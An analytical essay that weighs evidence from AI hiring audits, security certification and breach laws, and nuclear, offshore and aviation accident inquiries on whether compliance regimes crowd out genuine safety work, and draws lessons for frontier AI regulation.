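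Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 published audits, contained in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so employers did publish some unfavourable results. But some auditors had tested a tool on invented applicants with randomly generated scores, and 83% of the audits were missing information on race or sex for some applicants. If the software in the example above had also rejected 20 women whose sex the employer had not recorded, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of the published 0.8.

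The city department noticed little of this. A December 2025 review by the state comptroller, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), found that the department had identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

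Some employers changed their hiring without producing a document that researchers could count. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some companies had become cautious about the tools, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. The law also created customers for auditing firms, 11 of which appear in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. This crowding in is modest, because the required calculation is simple division and the harder part is getting the data. The studies counted documents and interviewed auditors, so they cannot show whether the law changed how much fairness research software vendors did.

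Frontier developers will find it harder to opt out or withhold data, because the American laws set numerical thresholds and Illinois auditors will have unredacted access. Regulators of frontier AI are more likely to share the city's inability to tell a good audit from a bad one, because judging a test for loss of control takes far more expertise than checking a ratio.

### Safety-washing and "anti-regulatory AI"

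Critics accuse AI companies of a version of symbolic compliance that needs no law. Safety-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means presenting work or results as safety progress when they are not, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. A company might publicise its safety team but give the team no power over releases, or choose a definition of safety that its products already meet. Customers and prospective employees relax, and the company loses a reason to attempt anything harder. (Critics make a related charge against safety benchmarks, whose scores may mostly reflect general ability.)

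Defenders reply that the comparison with greenwashing makes the critics' case look stronger than it is. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about which work makes advanced AI safer, so critics can use the accusation to dismiss anyone with different priorities. A team that stops a chatbot from giving sexist answers has made it safer in one respect. The accusation is fair if the company then presents that work as evidence that the model will stay under human control, but much weaker if the company states plainly which problem it has worked on.

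Independent checks would help to settle such disputes, but they appear to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for documenting and verifying safety claims, and examines ten research papers as a pilot. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-teaming study of its main claim. This is limited evidence, because the sample is small and only one person read the papers. An unchecked claim may well be true, but outsiders have no good way to tell it from safety-washing.

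Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue more broadly that companies use technical safety work itself to fend off rules. Some techniques help a company avoid existing law. For example, a messaging service that cannot read its users' encrypted messages has little to hand over when a government demands them. Other techniques influence future laws. In 2024 Anthropic, responding to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, cited the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to help evaluation practices mature. Yew and Judge argue that presenting evaluations in this way makes the industry the technical authority and steers governments towards voluntary commitments.

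The paper does not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and an evaluation can be both useful and politically convenient. The companies may also have been right, since a law prescribing immature tests could have forced researchers to spend their time on poor ones. California's later law, SB 53, supports either side. Companies write their own frameworks under it, much as Yew and Judge would predict, but the frameworks are more than voluntary because they are backed by fines.

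If Yew and Judge are right, the charge also complicates the case against regulation. Companies would be doing some of the safety research that a law might displace only because they hoped to prevent or soften that law. The threat of regulation would then have prompted research before any rule took effect, and a government that credibly ruled out regulation could lose some of it.

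## Statistical studies of security compliance and breaches

Computer security has decades of required controls, an industry of paid auditors, and failures that researchers can at least partly count. AI safety mostly lacks these. Security researchers can therefore ask whether organisations that meet security rules suffer fewer breaches (incidents in which an organisation loses data or someone obtains it without permission).

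### Why breaches are hard to count

Organisations often choose whether to certify, and careful ones may be more likely to do so. Others buy security products because they have just had a breach. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified organisations therefore mixes the effect of certification with differences that existed beforehand.

Many breaches also go unseen. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot over several months. The company apparently knew nothing until a journalist reported the theft, according to Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*

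Better security can increase the number of breaches a company records. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches a year and notices three. A rule then requires it to install monitoring software, after which it suffers six a year and notices five. Its recorded breaches have risen by two-thirds, although actual breaches have fallen by 40%.

### Certified shops with known flaws

Researchers can test whether certified systems are secure instead of counting breaches. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that handles card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Most online shops fill in a questionnaire and pay a firm to scan their website remotely every three months, rather than having an auditor inspect them.

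Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the industry's standards council, and fixed only what each service required. The best scanner found 21 flaws and certified the shop with 7 of the 29 still present, while the weakest found 7 and certified it with 25 still present. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required the researchers to close it. The best scanner also wrongly flagged a harmless currency menu as a security hole, so the researchers had to rewrite working code to pass.

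The team then checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from holding a certificate. The most common, on 63% of sites, was failing to check whether code loaded from elsewhere had been altered. More serious faults were rarer, with 14% of sites sending sensitive information unencrypted and 5% exposing a database. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that these sites held certificates, since banks require them, but could not confirm it.

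The standards themselves also have gaps, which better scanners would not fix. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) checked three standards line by line for what could go wrong at an organisation that followed each one exactly. They found 81 problems in the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules for protecting tax data, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in a standard for the North American electric grid. They rated 28 of the 148 as high or extremely high risk. Under the tax rules, for example, technicians need not check a backup before restoring it, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data.

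Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the problems, a sample weighted towards the most serious. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Two of the rejections came from New York City officials who said that organisations normally do more than the text requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) also describes organisations adding their own measures to fill gaps in the rules. The 148 problems therefore show weaknesses in the standards as written, but they do not show that organisations would be safer with no standard.

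The 2020 study also has some of the few figures on whose time compliance takes. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit. Another organisation assigned 10% of its workforce solely to compliance, and grid operators often spend a year preparing for an audit. This supports the premise that compliance work draws on technical staff. Stevens and colleagues did not record what the technicians would otherwise have done, so the figures do not measure how much security work the audits displaced.

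Some of the rules discouraged organisations from looking for security problems. PCI DSS added audit checks for companies that ran certain kinds of monitoring, so a company could avoid the checks by not running them. Grid operators could be fined for weaknesses they found and reported themselves. An expert who had helped write the grid standards told the researchers that this encouraged companies to do the minimum.

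### Breach notification laws

Other rules leave the choice of safeguards to the company and require it to tell people when their data has been lost or stolen. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and 45 states had such a law by the end of 2009. Supporters expected companies to improve security to avoid the embarrassment and cost of a notice, and they expected customers who received a notice to protect themselves.

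Recorded data breaches rose after states passed disclosure laws, because companies now had to report them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, therefore used victims' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission. They compared changes in these reports from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

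The estimated fall in identity theft grew from about 2% in a 2008 version of the study, which used data up to 2007, to 5.7% in a later draft (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports the earlier figure. In the later draft, Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the fall.

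The 6% fall was in all reported identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and post. According to the published abstract, breaches caused up to 35% of the cases with a known source. If the true share were 35%, a 6.1% fall in the total would be about a sixth of the identity theft that such laws could prevent.

It is less clear whether companies became more secure. The draft found an effect about a year after adoption but none at six or eighteen months, which is consistent with customers taking precautions for a while and then ignoring the letters. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, though the study measured strictness only coarsely. A later article, quoted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, argues that scholars should separate the laws' many features, such as notice to regulators and the right to sue.

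Hydari and colleagues tested whether customers punish a company that discloses a breach. They compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If customers were leaving, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business. They found no such loss over the 11 weeks from the disclosure. Their sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, but the figures for visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Companies may still fear lawsuits or regulators, which the study did not examine.

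### Exemptions for encryption

Many notification laws excuse a company from telling customers about a breach if the lost data was encrypted (scrambled so that only someone with a key can read it). Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied the effect of this exemption on 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% to 52% where a law gave a blanket exemption, and from 50% to 54% where a law did not.

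Hospitals with encryption had more publicised data losses. In an average year 1.9% of hospitals had such a loss, and encryption was associated with an increase of 0.4 percentage points in that share. Miller and Tucker used the exemptions to isolate hospitals that had adopted encryption because of the law, and for those hospitals the increase was about 1.5 points. This larger estimate depends on the assumption that the exemptions affected data losses only by encouraging encryption.

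The extra losses mostly involved mislaid equipment and fraud by insiders. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the key, and staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is protected. In one case, a thief took a nurse's laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients, along with the username and password that unlocked them.

The finding is surprising because the exemption lets hospitals avoid disclosing losses, so fewer should have become public. It does not show that encryption harmed patients, since many of the lost files may have been unreadable. The survey also recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that had encrypted a few machines counted the same as one that had encrypted everything.

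*NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they adopt suitable controls, such as the Cybersecurity Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework covers staff training and access to data as well as encryption, so it should leave fewer gaps than an exemption for one technology. A company could still adopt it mainly for the legal protection.

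### Voluntary and required security in hospitals

The effect of a rule may depend on how well an organisation already runs its security. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) analysed 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved security at those with immature security operations but made no difference at those with mature ones.

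When and why organisations invest in security also seem to matter. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) summarises a study of 2,386 hospitals over five years, in which security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer failures than those made in response to one. Outside pressure weakened the benefit of investing early, so voluntary spending was more effective than required spending. But hospitals that invest early without being told to may have better managers, which a law cannot provide.

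A federal programme for electronic health records asked hospitals to attest that they met certain standards, some of them on security. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) found that hospitals which attested had fewer external breaches at first but did not improve further the next year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first, perhaps because staff were still learning the new systems, and later fell. Research led by Corey Angst, reported in Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018), found that hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches.

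The strongest recent evidence on a common requirement, staff security training, comes from a randomised experiment. American health privacy rules require this training, and many organisations run it once a year. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, reports on ten rounds of fake phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a large health system over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual course were no less likely to fall for the emails. The researchers also randomly assigned some employees to receive training immediately after clicking on a bad link, which lowered later failure rates by less than two percentage points. An auditor can easily verify that everyone has finished a course, but in this case completion was a very poor guide to how people behaved. The experiment measured clicks,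 which are only one route to a breach.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, has a better reputation. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can use which accounts, and malware protection. Companies answer a questionnaire that an outside body reviews, and a higher level adds hands-on testing. The government requires a certificate for some of its contracts.

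Researchers at Lancaster University examined whether the controls would protect small companies' networks from attacks using 200 known weaknesses that can be exploited over the internet. The controls dealt with nearly all of the weaknesses, at least in part. This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks when a company applies them, but it does not show how many certified companies do.

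The government most often quotes the figure that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful companies may be more likely to certify, which could account for much of this difference. Suppose that careful companies make 1 claim per 100 each year, careless ones make 10, and certification changes nothing. If 90% of certified companies are careful and only 10% of the others are, certified companies will still make 79% fewer claims (1.9 per 100 against 9.1). A more convincing study would follow suppliers that had to certify to keep a government contract, and compare the change in their claims with the change at similar companies that did not have to certify.

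### Forced password changes

For decades, many organisations made employees change their passwords every few months. The practice had a respectable origin. A 1985 guideline from the US Department of Defense treated the chance of an attacker guessing a password as

P = L × R / S,

where L is how long the password stays in use, R is how many guesses the attacker can make in a given time, and S is the number of possible passwords. If the password lasts three months instead of twelve, P falls by three-quarters.

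The formula assumes that every password is random and unrelated to the one before. But people choose passwords they can remember, and when forced to change them they often make only a slight alteration, such as "Maple#1" to "Maple#2". NIST guidance first issued in the early 2000s helped spread the advice to use complicated passwords and change them frequently. Its main author, Bill Burr, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s.

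In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter published a study of old passwords from thousands of closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had made users change them every three months. Their software took one of a user's passwords and tried likely alterations. For 17% of accounts, it found a later password within five guesses, few enough to try on a live login page. With unlimited guesses against a stolen password file, it broke 41% within three seconds. Changing a password would therefore often have done little to stop an attacker who already had the old one.

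NIST took seven years to reverse its advice. In the 2017 revision of its guidelines, it advised organisations not to require regular password changes, but to force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. The 2025 revision prohibits systems that follow the guidelines from requiring regular changes.

Other rules changed more slowly. The 2016 tax-data standard that Stevens and colleagues examined still set password expiry periods, and they concluded that it forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own. The 2014 grid standard required password changes at least every 15 months where a system relied on passwords alone. PCI DSS required a change every 90 days until a new version in 2022 allowed continuous analysis of each account's security instead. Companies could keep using the old version until March 2024.

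Password expiry is a clear case of ossification, in which a requirement stays in force after better ones exist because rules refer to it. Expiry was easy to audit because an inspector could read the number of days from a settings page, whereas judging whether employees chose strong passwords took more work. A security manager who dropped expiry because of the 2010 experiment could still fail an audit.

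### Which features carry over to AI

The rules with the best results either required basic protections against well-understood attacks or made organisations disclose failures to the people affected. Required protections helped most where security had been poor. In AI, such requirements are well suited to preventing the theft of model weights, since ordinary security controls already work against many thieves. They are much less suited to finding out whether a model hides its aims, because nobody has a list of controls that would show this. If experienced frontier developers resemble the mature hospitals, requiring basic protections would also change less at those companies than at new ones.

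The duty to report serious AI incidents is similar to breach notification, but its effect will be much harder to measure. Americans reported more than 200,000 identity thefts in most years of the study by Romanosky and colleagues, enough to detect a change of a few per cent, while serious AI incidents are likely to be far rarer. The grid fines suggest that an AI law should punish companies for concealing a fault rather than for finding one, since punishing them for finding faults would give developers a reason to skip tests that the law does not require.

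The payment-card experiment may be the most useful to copy. A regulator could give evaluators a model that researchers had trained to have a known hidden fault, and record which evaluators found it. Developers choose their own auditor under the Illinois act, and this test would show whether that auditor is competent. The method would work less well for certificates that cover only a company's management system, because there may be no model to test.

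Rules also need a way to drop bad requirements. Stevens and colleagues reported their findings to the bodies responsible for the standards. The payment-card council changed one section in the next version of its standard. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. An outdated AI test could last as long as password expiry did unless someone at the regulator has the job of reading such reports and the power to withdraw a requirement before the next scheduled revision.

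## Accident inquiries in nuclear power and offshore drilling

Official inquiries into major accidents can find out what staff were paying attention to beforehand, because investigators read internal documents and can often question people under oath. Breach statistics show how often organisations fail but don't include this information. Since 1979, several inquiries have partly blamed an accident on people who equated following the rules with being safe.

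### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They also wrongly concluded from another instrument that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

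President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. According to Time's *Energy*, a news report on its findings, the commission concluded that the operators' training met the standards of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but that those standards were "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) also found that the industry and the NRC had come to equate meeting the regulations with safety. The rules had become so long and complicated that utilities, suppliers and the NRC itself put immense effort into ensuring compliance. This comes close to the claim that compliance work crowds out other safety work.

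The commission also described work that nobody had done properly. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake with the cooling. The reactor was not damaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. The NRC's reviews had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks, and small leaks had received much less study.

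The commission wanted strict federal standards and did not ask for fewer rules. But it warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", and urged the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. It did not establish that engineers would have studied small leaks if they had spent less time on compliance.

### Peer review by INPO

The industry responded in December 1979 by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes its inspections at the time. INPO inspected each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years. A typical team had 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the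 rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the site and two weeks watching people work there, then wrote a report that was deliberately not a checklist.

INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A grade of 5 would lead to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

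Executives interviewed for Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited this private criticism. One, whose company ran both nuclear and coal plants, said he always knew what was happening at his reactors but was less clear about his coal plants. Utilities also have a financial incentive, because the industry's mutual insurer sees the grades and charges better-rated sites less, and a utility that left INPO could lose its insurance.

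INPO also depends on the regulator. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on duty. Despite more than two years of peer pressure, the owner did not fix them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

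Inspecting other plants takes experts away from their own, but they also learn from it. INPO's then president said that some 13,000 people had taken part in peer reviews and had brought better techniques home (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). If he is right, auditing and improvement help each other here, which corresponds to a negative k in the worked example above. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

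Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell a great deal after the 1980s. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements, more regulation and stronger enforcement. INPO has also drawn the usual criticism of regulators. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls it "paperwork obsessed" and says a plant's dues cost about as much as its liability insurance.

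### Safety culture after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded while operators were running it at very low power during a test. Early accounts blamed the operators for breaking the rules. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a later analysis found that nobody had ever set out some of the most important operating principles, so the operators had not violated them. Nor had anyone told the plant's management how dangerous this type of reactor was at low power.

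The rules could not have protected people from a danger they did not cover. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), it defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". This means shared habits that put safety first even where no rule applies and no inspector is looking.

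The group stressed that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. It expected all organisations to reply that they already did all this, so it added a list of questions for self-examination, which it said was not a yes/no checklist. Seven years later, IAEA (1998) acknowledged that nobody had adequately summarised how to put the idea into practice.

The concept can also lead to circular reasoning. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find evidence of a bad culture, and they may then treat the accident as proof of it. The concept is useful to a regulator only if someone can recognise a bad culture before anything goes wrong.

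### Davis-Besse

Nobody did so at Davis-Besse in 2002. The industry had known for decades that the boric acid in this type of reactor's cooling water can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks and stays wet. The reactor's lid was made of carbon steel more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining underneath and metal tubes, called nozzles, passing through it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed a plant to run with up to 1 gallon per minute of leakage from unidentified sources. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the figures for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

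| Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| NRC limit | 1 |
| 1995 to mid-1998 | about 0.06 or less |
| Peak from mid-1998, mostly from a faulty valve | 0.8 |
| After workers repaired the valve in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Later estimate for the cracked nozzle beside the cavity | 0.025 |

After the repair, the plant still leaked more than twice as much as before. The NRC did not pursue the difference because the rate was far below the limit, but the leak that caused the damage was a fortieth of the limit.

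There were other signs. Boric acid clogged the air coolers so often that staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The coolers had rarely needed cleaning before, but the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, made it a routine task. Filters on the radiation monitors collected rust. An employee said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid during a shutdown in 2000. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought them significant. The plant restarted before workers had removed all the deposits.

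That spring the NRC began rating plants by colour, using inspection findings and figures reported by the owner. Inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, so they stopped reporting the leakage, which was under the limit. Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best available, until the corrosion was discovered, and it had fewer inspections because of its good reputation.

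In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year, which required shutting the reactors down. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its refuelling stop in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to a shutdown in mid-February instead.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor lid when it tipped to one side. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes the cavity they found beside it, which covered 20 to 30 square inches and went right through the carbon steel. Only the lid's lining, which wasn't designed to hold the reactor's pressure, was containing it. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Repairs,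 other work and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $640 million over two years.

FirstEnergy's own investigators conducted more than 120 interviews. Their presentation, *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (FENOC, 2002), says managers had concentrated on production since the mid-1990s and staff considered "minimum actions to meet regulatory requirements" adequate for nuclear safety. Bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

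This is strong evidence that a regulated metric can stop people from asking questions, but weak evidence of crowding out, because the investigators blamed the pressure to produce electricity, not the burden of compliance. For over a decade FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost of the work. Lighter rules would not obviously have changed that. The inspection that led to the discovery was a response to the regulator's request.

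Better enforcement might have prevented the damage. The NRC already prohibited any leakage through the reactor vessel wall, and FirstEnergy's investigators concluded that the plant's own corrosion programme would have prevented serious damage if it had been followed properly. Vacancies in the NRC's regional office had reduced inspections. France, by contrast, required plants to examine their nozzles at every refuelling, and more often once cracks appeared, which made it cheaper for owners to replace the lids than to keep the old ones.

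INPO did not prevent the damage either, as Greenpeace pointed out when the oil spill commission recommended a similar body for drilling. The GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs of declining safety in how owners ran their plants, but the NRC objected that this would involve it in management.

### Ownership, culture surveys and performance

American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power on the open market. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that were not sold. The new owners generated more electricity, and measured safety did not get worse and, if anything, improved. This is evidence against the claim that the pursuit of profit generally damages nuclear safety.

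A likely reason is that an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stops. The owner therefore has a reason to prevent faults that cause stoppages, but also to postpone an inspection that requires a shutdown, as FirstEnergy did. Studies like Hausman's also have to use recorded events and official data, and Davis-Besse looked good on such measures while its reactor lid was corroding.

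Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) used a survey of nearly 2,900 workers at almost every American nuclear site to test whether safety culture predicts performance. Sites where workers described a better safety culture tended to have better safety records at the time, but the evidence that the answers predicted later performance was weaker. With about 60 sites, a correlation of 0.26 would be statistically significant even though it accounts for only 7% of the variation between sites. A culture survey can therefore help an inspector decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for passing or failing a plant. Turning it into a regulated metric would give managers a reason to coach their staff on the answers.

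### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Offshore drilling allows a rough comparison between two kinds of regulation. On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked, and the fire and explosions killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found their inspections too superficial to test whether it was safe.

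Cullen recommended that every operator produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific use. British regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident, show what prevents it and say who keeps those protections working. The regulator must accept the case before the platform can operate.

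In an invented example, an operator expects one serious gas leak every ten years. One leak in ten would reach a spark, and the automatic shutdown fails to stop the gas in time one time in a hundred. Multiplying the three numbers gives one major fire in 10,000 years. The operator supports each number with leak records, studies of where gas would collect, and tests of the shutdown valves. It also has to show that the crew could escape if a fire started anyway.

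The calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the rates used stay accurate. If poor maintenance makes the valves fail one time in ten, fires become ten times as likely as calculated. If the same electrical fault can both ignite the gas and disable the valves, multiplying the separate probabilities greatly underestimates the risk. A good regulator therefore looks for hazards the operator has left out and checks whether the valves on the platform work as described in the document.

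### Deepwater Horizon

The United States kept a more prescriptive system, in which the government set detailed requirements and inspectors checked that companies met them. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. As *Changing Business as Usual* explains, there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well, and none on the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the well to see whether oil or gas flows in. The crew misread this test hours before the blowout.

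Government rules relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was the industry's main lobbying group. An industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected what almost every company could already achieve. The institute had also resisted a rule requiring each company to have a complete safety management system.

The rig's injury record did not indicate the risk of a blowout. Managers from BP, which operated the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting on the day of the blowout, partly to praise the crew for seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Such injuries mostly come from falls, lifting and moving equipment, and a company can prevent many of them with handrails, gloves and reminders, whereas the risk of a blowout depends on the design of the well, the cement and how people interpret pressure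 readings. BP had reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period that included an explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers.

Even a record of blowouts would have been weak evidence of how safe a single rig was. If a well-run rig has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 100 chance, the badly run rig still has a 93% chance of going seven years without a blowout, compared with 99% for the well-run rig.

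A few weeks before the accident, the rig's crew took part in a survey that Transocean had itself commissioned. The survey report described the rig as "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", but 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger. The report also concluded that Transocean's crews probably did not know all the hazards they faced, but the survey did not prevent the blowout.

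From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, often while working for the same companies. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and culture matter. But most offshore deaths do not come from blowouts, so the comparison partly shares the injury record's weakness as a measure of blowout risk. Australia also used safety cases and still had a major blowout at the Montara field in 2009, though a separate authority regulated well design there.

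The inquiry is also relevant to the claim that regulation reduces research. Tad Patzek, who chaired the petroleum engineering department at the University of Texas, told Congress in 2010 that the oil industry had eliminated most of its research capabilities and that university research was "permanently starved of funding". He had an interest in more funding, but the government's chief offshore regulator heard similar concerns from the heads of other departments. Research declined even though the rules demanded little, so companies cannot be relied on to put the time they save on compliance into safety research.

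The commission recommended that the government make its prescriptive rules at least as rigorous as those of other oil-producing countries, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). It therefore did not treat safety cases as a substitute for specific requirements.

### When the safety case became paperwork

A safety case can turn into symbolic compliance. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009), explained that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the plane's safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and that another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

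The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It contained many errors and missed the most serious dangers. The inquiry, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became "a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He also found faults such as excessive length in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases.

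The Nimrod case weakens the argument that flexible rules prevent box-ticking. The safety case regime let the engineers investigate whatever they considered most dangerous, but they set out to confirm what they already believed. Paying an independent adviser did not correct this. The same could happen with the frameworks AI companies write for themselves, or with the safety cases some researchers propose for AI models.

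### Successes that nobody investigates

Inquiries examine failures, and investigators already know the outcome. Rust on a filter looks like an obvious warning in hindsight, but plants like Davis-Besse produce several hundred problem reports every month, and most lead to nothing. Inquiries also do not usually count the organisations that had the same attitude to rules but no accident.

Accident inquiries also rarely examine strict rules that worked, but the oil spill commission described one case. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to causes other than combat about once every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof that the materials, construction and testing of every system that keeps water out meet its standards. The officials who certify a submarine are separate from those responsible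 for its cost and schedule. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. Submarines improved in other ways over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole change, but heavy paperwork and a strong safety culture can evidently coexist.

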